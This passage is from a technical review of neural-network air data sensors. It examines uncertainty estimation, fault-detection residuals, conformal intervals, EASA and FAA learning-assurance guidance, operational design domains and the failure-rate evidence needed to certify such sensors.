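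Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, trained two networks on 645 simulated airfoil flows at angles of attack from about −2.5° to 12.5°. They compared the networks' uncertainty on 159 new cases inside that range with that on 196 cases up to 2.5° outside it. One network used dropout, and the other ended in a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from a set of reference points. They ran a similar test on cars, training on fastbacks and testing on notchbacks, which have a similar rear end, and on estates, which have a blunter one.

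The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing at random would give 0.5.

| Unfamiliar cases | Gaussian process | Dropout | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoils outside the range of angles | 0.91 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Notchback cars | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Estate cars | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

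No method identified the notchbacks as outside the training data, but this did little harm because the ensemble's pressure error was only 4% higher on them than on fastbacks. On the estates, its error rose by 35% but its uncertainty rose by only 11%. The uncertainty was therefore usually enough to identify an estate as outside the training data, but it greatly understated the increase in error.

Unfamiliar conditions were easier to detect in the airfoil test than they would be for an air data estimator. The airfoil networks received the angle of attack as an input, so an unfamiliar angle appeared directly in the input data. An air data estimator has to infer the angle from pressures or vibrations alone.

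Even a score of 0.91 can come with many false alarms. If both sets of uncertainties follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar cases also flags about 39% of the familiar ones. With a score of 0.77, it flags 72%.

Measured rates on simulated control tasks are similar or somewhat better. With thresholds set to catch 95% of anomalous time steps, the best detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) raised false alarms on 38% of the normal ones. The best detector in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which examines how the state changes after each control action, reduced this to 13%. At ten checks a second, that is still more than one false alarm a second. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before warning the pilot, but this delays the warning and gives a real fault longer to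 affect the controls.

Other results give little reason to expect detection to work better on air data. *TS-OOD* (Gungor, Rios and colleagues, 2025) tested detection methods on several kinds of time series and found that most of the leading ones performed poorly. *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (2026) tested ways to detect unfamiliar cases when networks are used to design airfoils. Ensemble disagreement scored 0.85, compared with 0.96 for the best alternative. On a gas turbine combustor, the scores were 0.62 and 0.75.

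### Conflict with other instruments

The third kind of warning compares the estimate with a value from another source. The difference is called a residual, and an alarm sounds when it exceeds a set bound. The other source can be a probe, or it can be the equations of motion. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Augmented Imagefication*, set out those equations in full. With the wings level and no sideslip, the one for airspeed reduces to

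$$\dot V = a_x\cos\alpha + a_z\sin\alpha - g\sin(\theta-\alpha) ,$$

where $a_x$ and $a_z$ are again the accelerometer readings and $\theta$ the pitch angle. Suppose the estimated airspeed drops by 10 m/s in two seconds while the right-hand side says the aircraft is slowing by 0.5 m/s every second. The aircraft should have lost 1 m/s, which leaves a residual of 9 m/s. Unless the headwind fell by that much, the estimate is wrong.

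The equation describes only changes in airspeed, so an estimate that is steadily 5 m/s too high passes the check. An estimate that drifts slowly also passes, because at any moment a drift of 0.05 m/s every second looks the same as a small accelerometer bias, even though it adds up to 9 m/s in three minutes.

Comparing the estimate with a pitot probe's reading does catch a steady error, provided the estimator does not use the probe's pressure. Such comparisons have been tested on flight data, but to find faults in the probe, with the model as the reference. In *Data-Driven Schemes for Robust Fault Detection of Air Data System Sensors*, Fravolini and Valigi (2019) added artificial pitot faults to recordings from a P92 light aircraft. Their method detected faults smaller than 1 m/s and was robust against false alarms. It adjusts its model during the flight, which helps with differences between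 flights but could also make it miss a fault that grows slowly enough for the model to adapt to it.

The bound can also vary. Fravolini (2018), in *Experimental interval models for the robust Fault Detection*, replaced the fixed bound with a predicted interval and reported few false alarms in every phase of flight. Balzano, Fravolini and Crispoltoni (2018), in *Air data sensor fault detection with an augmented floating limiter*, found that adaptive bounds detected faults in airspeed and flow angles substantially sooner than fixed ones.

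These are the strongest results for any of the three warnings because they come from real aircraft and real air data, but they are about broken probes. If a learned estimator and a probe disagree during an unusual manoeuvre, the residual alone cannot show which is wrong, though a third source might. Switching off the probe based on the residual alone could be the worse choice.

Some researchers train a network to diagnose faults. Zhao and colleagues gave their network air data and inertial signals from six combinations of aircraft and flight conditions, and it classified the faults with 98.7% accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 1.3% of fault-free samples and checked once a second, it would raise about 47 false alarms an hour. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) identifies which of 18 sensors has failed, but assumes that the failure has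 already been detected by other means, without delay.

Another approach is to give the monitor the aircraft's current manoeuvre. *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones* (2026) describes a monitor that detects damaged propellers and motors by sound, and uses this information so that the normal sounds of a manoeuvre aren't flagged as faults. The monitor was trained on recordings of healthy drones, so a manoeuvre missing from those recordings could still cause a false alarm.

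### Turning past errors into an interval

Instead of an alarm, an estimator can give a range, such as 60 ± 3 m/s. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the width so that the range contains the true value at a stated rate. The engineer runs the finished network on $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training and sorts the sizes of its errors. To miss at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, the half-width of the interval is the $k$-th smallest error, where

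$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and a 90% target, $k$ is 90. The reasoning is short. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of them it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old ones. Nothing in this depends on how the network works or on the shape of the error distribution.

It does depend on exchangeability, which means that the old and new errors would be just as likely in any other order. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, show how to satisfy this condition. Their monitor warns a test pilot 0.25 seconds before the sideways acceleration exceeds a limit. They simulated a rudder manoeuvre on aircraft with randomly varied properties until they had 50 unsafe runs, and took one score from each. The runs were independent draws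 from the same simulator, so the scores were exchangeable. In a test on 500 further runs, the monitor's rate of missed warnings stayed within the chosen limit.

With fifty runs, however, $k$ can be at most 50, so the lowest miss rate the formula can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Guaranteeing 1 in 1,000 would take 999 runs. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so a monitor that sounds all the time would meet it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates on a robot's successful runs instead, which limits false alarms but not misses.

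Flight recordings break the assumption because neighbouring errors are alike. Suppose each flight has its own sensor offset, which causes nearly all the error. Five half-hour flights sampled ten times a second give 90,000 errors. For a 90% interval, the formula uses the 81,001st smallest, which comes from the flight with the largest offset. A sixth flight is as likely as any of the others to have the largest offset of the six, so there is a 17% chance that its offset exceeds the interval. If it does, nearly every estimate on that flight falls outside. The data effectively contain five independent errors, and a 90% interval requires at least nine.

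A shift in conditions does more damage to uncertainty estimates. Tangsali and colleagues used a simpler correction than conformal prediction, rescaling each network's uncertainty to match its errors on airfoil cases inside the training range. Outside that range, typical errors were 4.7 times the predicted standard deviation for the Gaussian process and 2 times for dropout. If the errors were normally distributed, intervals meant to contain 95% of the true values would have contained about 33% and 66%. Dropout's ratio was lower partly because its network was already inaccurate inside the range, with an average error of 18%, compared with 8.5% for the Gaussian process.

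Uncertainty intervals sometimes remain reliable when conditions differ from those in training. In *A Bayesian latent Gaussian process framework for aerodynamic uncertainty quantification*, Davis and Renganathan (2026) used a few measurements to correct a model built from approximate data. Between 94.2% and 95.8% of the model's predictive samples fell inside the measured 95% intervals, and they also report high accuracy beyond the measured settings. The approximate data may have helped by supplying a trend where there were no measurements.

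### One interval for constant and changing conditions

Even when the assumption holds, the stated coverage rate of a conformal interval is an average over all conditions, so coverage can be lower in some of them. Smith and colleagues did not calculate conformal intervals, and no published test of them on a learned air data estimator appears to exist, but the Sandia results can serve as an example. In the seven runs at zero angle, 90% of the unfiltered speed errors were below 7.15 m/s. An engineer who pooled those runs would therefore give every speed a 90% interval of ±7.15 m/s.

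In each constant run, 90% of the errors were below 3.5 m/s, so the interval is more than twice as wide as necessary. In the changing runs, the 90th-percentile error ranged from 4 to 9 m/s, so the interval is too narrow for at least one of them. Each run supplied 100 test windows. The table shows the extreme case, in which all the misses fall in the changing runs.

| | Constant runs | Changing runs | All runs |
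|---|---|---|---|
| Test windows | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Errors above 7.15 m/s | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Share inside the interval | 100% | 77% | 90% |

The average coverage also depends on how much of the flight is steady. On a flight that is steady 95% of the time, the same interval would contain the true speed almost 99% of the time. An engineer checking only this overall figure would think the interval cautious, even though it would miss the true speed nearly a quarter of the time during manoeuvres.

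One remedy is to calibrate separately, which here would give intervals of about ±3.5 m/s for constant conditions and up to ±9 m/s for changing ones. The software then has to select the right interval without relying on the airspeed estimate itself. Gyroscopes can show that the aircraft is turning or pitching, but they may not register a gust until it has changed the airspeed.

Another remedy is to vary the interval's width continuously. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026), which predicts the pressure on cars, divides each error by a predicted error size before ranking it, so the interval is wider where errors are usually larger. But the predicted error size is also learned from data, so in an unfamiliar manoeuvre it can be too small for the same reasons that the estimate is wrong.

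## What aviation authorities ask as proof of generalisation

Before a learned sensor enters service, aviation authorities want evidence that it will be accurate on flights missing from its training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to declare the conditions in which the sensor is meant to work and to test it across all of them. If the conditions declared for an angle-of-attack sensor leave out how fast the angle changes, the tests may not cover rapid changes. Rules specific to machine learning are still unfinished, so EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handle applications case by case.

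### Why tracing the code is not enough

Engineers normally assure flight software by linking every line of code to a written requirement. An Airbus A330, for example, compares three airspeed measurements and rejects one that differs too much from the other two. An engineer can state that rule, point to the code that implements it, and test that code by supplying three speeds, one of them wrong. Engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, because untested code may contain a mistake or a function that no requirement calls for.

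These methods work poorly for a function learned from data. Quindlen and Langelaan's glider network consists of a few lines of arithmetic and 151 adjustable numbers. Engineers can trace the arithmetic to a requirement, but not the individual numbers. All 151 help to meet a requirement such as an error below 1°, and nobody can say what any one of them is for. Structural coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can produce 100% coverage. Engineers could reach that figure with a single pressure reading from level flight and learn nothing about the network's accuracy near stall.

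Conventional assurance can still show that the flight computer does the network's arithmetic correctly, but not that training produced the right weights.

### Learning assurance

EASA calls the additional work learning assurance. It covers the planned, systematic steps developers take to find and correct errors in the learning process. They should then be able to show, with adequate confidence, that the component performs as required, generalises well enough and tolerates disturbances.

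Developers of an angle-of-attack sensor might start by requiring 95% of errors to be below 1° in every declared condition. They would check the training labels, because a network trained on readings from a badly zeroed vane will reproduce the vane's error. They would keep the test flights separate from the training flights and record which flights went into each version of the network. After converting the network to run on the flight computer, they would test it again, because rounding its weights can change its estimates.

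Most of these steps correspond to numbered objectives in EASA's guidance. Two objectives bear directly on transients. DM-08 concerns whether the data cover the declared conditions, and LM-04 calls for measurable limits on how much worse the network could perform on new data.

### A declared domain for an angle-of-attack sensor

The declared set of conditions is called the operational design domain. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) explain how to describe one in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. They divide its variables into the environment, the aircraft's operation and the health of the system. Each variable has a permitted range and, where relevant, a distribution of how often its values occur over time. Their examples of operational variables include angle of attack and its rate of change.

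The table applies this to a small drone with pressure ports in a wing 0.2 m from front to back. The values are illustrative.

| Variable | Range | Fastest change | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 10 to 25 m/s | 5 m/s every second | Pressure differences grow with its square |
| Angle of attack | −5° to 15° | 60° per second, up or down | Near stall, the pressures depend on the direction of movement |
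| Sideslip | −10° to 10° | 40° per second | The fuselage disturbs the flow over the wing |
| Vertical wind | 2 m/s, up or down | 2 m/s in 0.2 seconds | A gust changes the angle before the drone has moved |
| Altitude | Sea level to 3,000 m | Slow | Thinner air lowers the Reynolds number, which can shift the stall |
| Propeller and control surfaces | Idle to full power, full travel | Full travel in 0.2 seconds | Both alter the pressures on the wing |
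| Pressure ports | All working, or any one blocked | Sudden or gradual | A blocked port produces an unfamiliar pattern |

A drone that pitches up and down by 5° twice a second reaches about 60° per second in the middle of each swing, so that rate is not extreme.

The developers also have to say which combinations of airspeed and angle of attack the domain contains. Suppose the drone can only just fly level at 10 m/s, with an angle of attack of 15°. An upward gust of 2 m/s then adds 11° and raises it to 26°, far outside the declared range. An ordinary gust could therefore take the sensor outside its domain, even though each range looks reasonable by itself. The developers would have to raise the minimum speed or extend the range of angles.

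Other combinations of speed and angle can't occur. Lift at a fixed angle grows with the square of the speed, so at 15° and 25 m/s this wing would produce 6.25 times the drone's weight. If the structure can carry only four times the weight, the developers can leave out 15° at speeds above 20 m/s. They must still include a pull-up to 15° at 19 m/s, even though pilots seldom fly one.

Kaakai and colleagues also want developers to check the network at the limits of its domain, including feasible cases where several variables reach their limits at once. For this drone, one such case is the fastest pitch-up at the highest permitted angle, when the airflow is most likely to lag behind the wing's motion.

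A network's domain can be smaller than that of the component that contains it. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off function specified for altitudes down to 1,300 feet below sea level. There are too few recordings from below sea level to train on, so the network handles only higher altitudes and other parts of the system have to handle the rest. An altimeter can show whether the aircraft is within the network's domain. This is harder to check for an angle-of-attack sensor, because part of its domain is defined by the quantity it estimates. If the true angle is 18°, which is outside the domain, and the network reports 11°, which is inside it, a check on the reported angle will miss the problem.

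### How a list of ranges hides transients

EASA's guidance calls for "coverage of the whole ODD [operational design domain] by the test data set". Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, note in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that an ODD is often just a list, and that there is no standard way to show that tests cover it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives developers limited guidance on turning assumptions about how an aircraft will operate into a domain for the network.

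Stefani and colleagues propose dividing each variable into bands, so that each combination of bands forms a cell. They then remove the cells that are impossible or irrelevant to safety and check that every remaining cell contains at least one test example. They tried this on a collision-avoidance system whose variables include the vertical speeds of both aircraft. Physical constraints removed about 60% of the cells, and the method listed the cells that still needed tests.

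Suppose the drone's developers declare only the ranges of airspeed and angle of attack. Bands of 1 m/s and 1° divide these ranges into 15 × 20 = 300 cells, before excluding impossible combinations. A wind-tunnel team can achieve 100% coverage by holding the wing still once in each remaining cell.

Suppose they also add the rate of change of the angle, in five bands: falling quickly, falling slowly, held, rising slowly and rising quickly. This makes 1,500 cells, and the same recordings fill only 300 of them, leaving the 1,200 cells for transients empty. Coverage drops to 20%, although neither the network nor the data has changed.

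In the Sandia experiment, such a gap would have hidden the larger speed errors in the runs with changing speed. If the declared domain contained only speeds and angles, a developer could submit the constant-speed runs alone, and the authority could not tell from the domain that runs with changing speed were missing.

Kaakai and colleagues use the term novelty for data that appear to lie inside a domain only because the domain's description lacks a variable. They warn that software may be unable to detect such data in flight, because the variable that would reveal them is missing. Pitching is fairly easy to add to the description, since gyroscopes measure it, but wind is much harder. Brandl and Battipede's network gave wrong estimates in strong vertical winds even though every input stayed within its training range. The drone's developers could declare a vertical wind limit of 2 m/s, but without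 a wind sensor the pilot and the software might both be unable to detect when the wind exceeded it.

Filling every cell would not prove that the sensor is accurate. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. A single example per cell is particularly weak evidence of accuracy when the sensor is noisy, because the error in that example could be small by chance.

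In a September paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions that could reveal such gaps, including "What should the system not be used for?" and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. A developer who had tested only angles held constant would have to answer the first question by listing manoeuvres as an excluded use.

### What a generalisation bound guarantees

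A generalisation bound limits how much more often a network can fail in use than it did in tests. Let failure mean an error above 2°. If the network fails on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ test examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its failure rate in use, $p$, satisfies

$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, under which a test understates the true rate by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. With 10,000 examples and $\delta$ = 1%, the added term is 0.015. If 1% of the test estimates fail, the developer can be 99% confident that at most 2.5% will fail in use.

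The formula omits the number of weights because the developers finished the network before testing it. If they use the training data instead of the test data, the bound becomes much looser, because training selects one network from an enormous number of candidates, some of which will fit the examples by luck. With $N$ candidates, $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(N/\delta)$. The glider network's 151 weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, allow $2^{4832}$ candidates. With about 3,250 training examples, the added term is 0.72, so a network that never failed in training might still fail 72% of the time. The Sandia network has about 200,000 weights, so its bound would be far above 100% and therefore uninformative.

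Researchers have derived tighter bounds, but these must be interpreted carefully. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, on research completed in 2024, lists misunderstanding generalisation bounds among the common pitfalls in development. Some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so the network with the better score may perform worse on new data. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a mixture of theory and extensive testing as the typical way to meet objective LM-04.

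Bounds of this kind also assume that the test examples are independent, but windows from the same flight are not. If 10,000 windows from 20 flights are equivalent to only 20 independent examples, the added term is 0.34, and the bound is nearly useless.

A more serious limitation for transients is that the bound, like the coverage rate of a conformal interval, holds only for the mix of conditions in the test data. Suppose a sensor fails on 1% of its estimates in steady flight and 20% in transients. If the test data are 95% steady flight, it fails on about 2% of them, and with 10,000 independent examples the bound on its failure rate is about 3.5%. On a training flight that is half transients, it fails on 10.5% of its estimates. More test data with the original mix would only bring the bound closer to 2%.

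Developers can avoid this by calculating a separate bound for each condition, provided the declared domain distinguishes the conditions, but this takes far more data. Keeping the added term to 5 percentage points at 99% confidence requires 921 independent examples per condition, or about 1.4 million for all 1,500 cells of the drone's domain. Developers would probably have to merge cells into broader groups, such as held, gentle and abrupt movement, and justify treating each group as one condition.

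### The European guidance and proposals

The learning assurance objectives are in EASA's current guidance, Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with them under human oversight. EASA says applicants can use the paper to prepare for certification until formal rules or accepted means of compliance exist, but that it is not definitive guidance. EASA can make it part of an individual project by referring to it in a certification review item, a document that records how the applicant will settle a particular question.

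According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and no learned component at development assurance level A or B. These levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety.

The MLEAP report evaluates practical ways to meet the objectives. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years testing methods on air traffic control speech, photographs of aircraft damage and a collision-avoidance system for drones. They identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. No method was sufficient by itself, and all required expert judgement.

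The contractors recommend using the operational design domain to decide which data to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to find what is still missing. For an air data sensor, large errors in pull-ups would be a reason to fly more pull-ups. None of their three cases involved estimating a continuous quantity from a changing flow, so the report contains no tested procedure for that task. The report has no legal force and expresses the contractors' opinions, but EASA (2024) said it would support both the agency's rulemaking and the joint industry standard.

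EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications and guidance on trustworthiness, and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had not responded to them by 10 September, so the proposal is not yet binding.

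A second proposal will apply these general standards to particular areas of aviation. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* says EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but EASA had not yet done so when Ryan reported in September. The second proposal may matter more than the first to the maker of an air data sensor, because EASA intends the rulemaking to amend the certification specifications, the technical standards it uses to approve aircraft and equipment.

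On 3 June 2026, EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. Like Issue 02, it is guidance, not law. Issue 02 already covered fixed networks trained on labelled flights, so the new techniques add little for an airspeed or angle-of-attack estimator of that kind.

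### The joint industry standard

US and European authorities accept DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C, as a way to show that conventional software meets their rules. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a counterpart for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It would treat the network and the processing of its inputs and outputs as a single component. For the drone, that component would include any filter that smooths the angle estimates, so the developers would have to account for the filter's delay as well as the network's error.

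The first edition of the joint SAE International and EUROCAE standard will cover only networks that stay fixed after training on labelled data, at assurance level C or below. In their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the two bodies explained that developers must first assess the hazards of failure, and cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B. Their committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels. The standard could therefore exclude an air data sensor with good test results if its failure would be hazardous enough to require level A or B.

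Work on the standard has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and that August the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027. After publication, the authorities would still have to recognise the standard before it became an accepted means of compliance.

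### The position in the United States

The FAA has taken a case-by-case approach. In its 2024 roadmap, it favours using existing certification processes and starting with applications where failure matters least. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in service, and will start with learned systems.

When existing methods don't cover part of a project, the FAA and the applicant agree on a solution in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace did this for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It supplied the network's operational design domain, a description of its training data and process, and test results, and the FAA then approved a means of compliance. The approval is a useful precedent for the kinds of evidence required, but a poor guide to how much evidence an angle-of-attack sensor would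 need, because the network was at level D and the pilot was free to ignore its advice.

The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page, last updated on 28 September 2026, listed no draft policies. US researchers are still looking for suitable methods. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* explores an argument for assuring a neural network at the highest level, based on general properties that the finished system should have.

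The FAA is also concerned that the draft industry standard emphasises the development process too much and the finished model too little. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence: precision, behaviour inside and outside the domain, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data.

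Sensitivity would be a useful test near stall, where the lift curve flattens and a small error in pressure can cause a large error in angle. The FAA describes completeness as the data covering the valid values of the inputs, which could miss a transient. A wing pitching up through 14° may produce nearly the same pressures as one held still at a lower angle. A developer with only steady recordings could then have examples of all the relevant pressures but none of a wing in motion. To show that the data are complete, the developer would also have to include the rate of change, or a short history of the pressures, among the inputs.

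## Whether a learned sensor can be approved, and in what role

The same network could be an aircraft's only source of angle of attack, a backup for vanes that have failed, or a check on vanes that still work. The evidence needed for approval depends on what happens when the network is wrong, and engineers disagree about which of these roles a learned sensor can fill.

Some expect authorities to approve learned sensors as primary instruments after thorough testing across a declared domain. *Survey of Certifiable Air Data Systems for Urban Air Mobility* (Lerro, 2020) argues that neural estimates of angle of attack and sideslip are good enough to replace vanes on small passenger aircraft that take off vertically. EASA also accepts that such testing can support approval, though at first only at assurance level C or below. In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, Dalla Corte (2026), working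 with Leonardo's helicopter division, proposes a certification process for networks that estimate a quantity and applies it to a system that helps line up a helicopter with a runway.

Others would use a learned sensor only beside conventional instruments. Smith and colleagues suggest that their vibration sensors "could augment conventional air data instrumentation". Lerro would also keep the pitot probe, because estimated airspeeds are much less accurate than current rules require, but would replace the vanes.

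It is easier to find aircraft that use equations for critical functions than published arguments for preferring them. *Hybrid Air Data System Architecture* (Rovelli, Brandl and colleagues, 2024) describes a Leonardo trainer that checks its only angle-of-attack probe against an estimate from the lift equation. Brandl had written a thesis on neural estimators four years earlier. The paper doesn't argue that a network would have been unacceptable, but using an equation let the team follow the ordinary standard for flight software.

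### One failure in a billion hours

A failure that could destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which authorities take to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Lerro reports the same limit in EASA's conditions for commercial vertical take-off aircraft. For a private vertical take-off aircraft with a single passenger, the limit is once in ten million hours.

Lerro rates an unannounced loss of angle-of-attack data as catastrophic if the autopilot is flying, because the autopilot may go on using the bad value, and as hazardous if a pilot is at the controls. If the system announces the loss, the rating is "major", a less severe class.

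Suppose a sensor fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it survives a test of $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

After $n$ hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$ per hour, because at any higher rate a test without failures would happen less than 5% of the time. A bound of one in a billion per hour therefore requires three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. A single failure in that time would raise the bound to about $4.7/n$, and the fleet would have to fly for nearly 600 more years without another failure to bring it back to one in a billion.

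Two papers from 1993 made this case against relying on tests alone. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that models of how software improves as engineers fix its faults do not avoid the need for enormous amounts of testing. Running several separately written programs side by side does not avoid it either, because nobody can show by experiment that the programs fail independently at such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if engineers know only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is about an even chance that it will fail in the next 1,000.

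Conventional flight software hasn't passed a three-billion-hour test either, but engineers can check its logic line by line. They can't check a network's weights that way, so approval of a learned sensor would depend far more on tests.

### 25.6 seconds of test data from 16 runs

Smith and colleagues call their wind-tunnel experiment a proof of concept, and its test data could not support a claim about failure rates. The 16 test blocks last 25.6 seconds in all and contain 1,600 windows. Even if all 1,600 estimates had stayed within some error limit and the windows were independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/1,600, or 0.19% per window. An hour of flight contains 225,000 windows, so that rate would mean about 420 failures an hour.

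But windows from the same run tend to share errors, so they are not independent trials. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} ,$$

where $n$ is the total number of windows, $m$ is the number in each run and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of two windows from the same run. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the 1,600 windows are worth 147 independent ones. If it is 0.5, they are worth 32, and if it is 1, they are worth 16. Smith and colleagues do not report this correlation, but it is unlikely to be near zero, since taking the median of six windows reduced the average error much less than it would have if the errors were independent.

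Even if all 16 runs succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 17% per run. (The $3/n$ shortcut gives 19% because it is less accurate for small numbers of runs.) This bound applies only to more runs of the same sort. The researchers chose the conditions, used one cone in one tunnel and trained on part of every run, so the 16 runs are not a random sample of flights.

### Average errors and operating limits

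The average error can be small even if a few errors are large enough to cause an accident. US rules for large aeroplanes give a sense of how large that is. Section 25.1323 allows an installed airspeed system an error of 3% or five knots, whichever is greater, excluding indicator error. Section 25.207 requires the stall warning to begin above the stall speed by at least 5% or five knots, whichever is greater. That margin applies when the aircraft is slowing by no more than one knot per second, which is nearly steady flight.

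A stall warning set at 5% above the stalling speed would begin about 1.6° of angle of attack before the stall. In level flight the lift coefficient varies with the inverse square of the speed, so at that speed it is 9.3% below its maximum. The 1.6° figure assumes a maximum of 1.5 and uses the slope of 0.085 per degree that Brandl measured on the ultralight. The real margin is somewhat wider because the lift curve flattens near the stall.

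Before filtering, the Sandia network's mean error in angle was 0.50°, less than a third of this margin. But one in ten estimates was off by more than 1.13°, and the worst was off by 4.00°, enough to delay a warning until after the stall. A cone does not stall like a wing, so this comparison shows only the scale of the errors.

The speed errors follow the same pattern. In the runs at nonzero angles, the mean error was 0.28% and the 90th percentile was 0.51%, both well below the 3% limit, but the maximum was 7.76%. The median filter reduced the maximum to 0.76%, but on only 14.4 seconds of test data, and an hour of flight is 250 times as long. The tunnel's reference speed is also uncertain by about 7%, so the experiment could not have shown compliance with a 3% limit even if the network had matched the reference exactly.

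Dalla Corte proposes judging networks by their exceedance rate, the share of estimates whose error is above a set threshold. This is much closer to what an authority needs than an average error, but the rate still has to be converted into failures per flight hour, which the thesis leaves to future work. At 62.5 estimates a second, an exceedance rate of one in a million means a large error every four and a half hours on average. A single bad estimate lasting 16 milliseconds is usually harmless because a filter can remove it. Several seconds of bad estimates may be harmful, and the exceedance rate alone does not show whether errors are scattered or consecutive.

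### What a backup has to survive

A backup seems to need much less evidence, because an accident requires both the probes and the backup to fail:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{probes fail}) \times P(\text{backup fails, given that the probes have failed}) .$$

Suppose all the probes on an aircraft fail together once in ten million flight hours. To keep the combined rate at one in a billion flight hours, the backup can fail in at most one of every 100 such cases. By the $3/n$ rule, 300 trials without a failure would be enough to show this.

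However, 300 ordinary flights would not be adequate trials, because the trials have to resemble the moments when probes fail. A network trained on routine flights would have few examples of conditions like the stall of Air France flight 447. If it failed in half of such emergencies, the combined failure rate would be 50 times the limit.

The backup may also need a signal from the sensor that has failed. In the system Lerro favours, the network needs both pitot and static pressure to estimate angle of attack, so losing either pressure means losing the estimate too. The second probability in the formula is then 1, and the backup adds no protection against that failure. Vibration sensors have an advantage because they need neither a pitot probe nor a vane. Ice on the aircraft could still change how the skin vibrates, so developers would have to test for that.

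Another way to reduce the burden is to add a monitor that announces the sensor's failures. An announced failure counts as major rather than catastrophic, and Lerro's limit for major failures is one in 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred aircraft could fly in a year. But unannounced failures remain catastrophic, so the monitor can miss only one failure in 10,000. If it missed 5%, the rate researchers set for the detectors in the simulated control tests, unannounced failures would be 500 times too frequent.

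| Role of the learned sensor | Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only source, with no warning of failure | One per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |
| Main source, with an independent monitor | Sensor: one per 100,000 hours; monitor: one miss in 10,000 failures | 300,000 hours, and 30,000 failures that the monitor detects |
| Backup for probes that fail together once in ten million hours | One in 100 probe failures | 300 probe failures |

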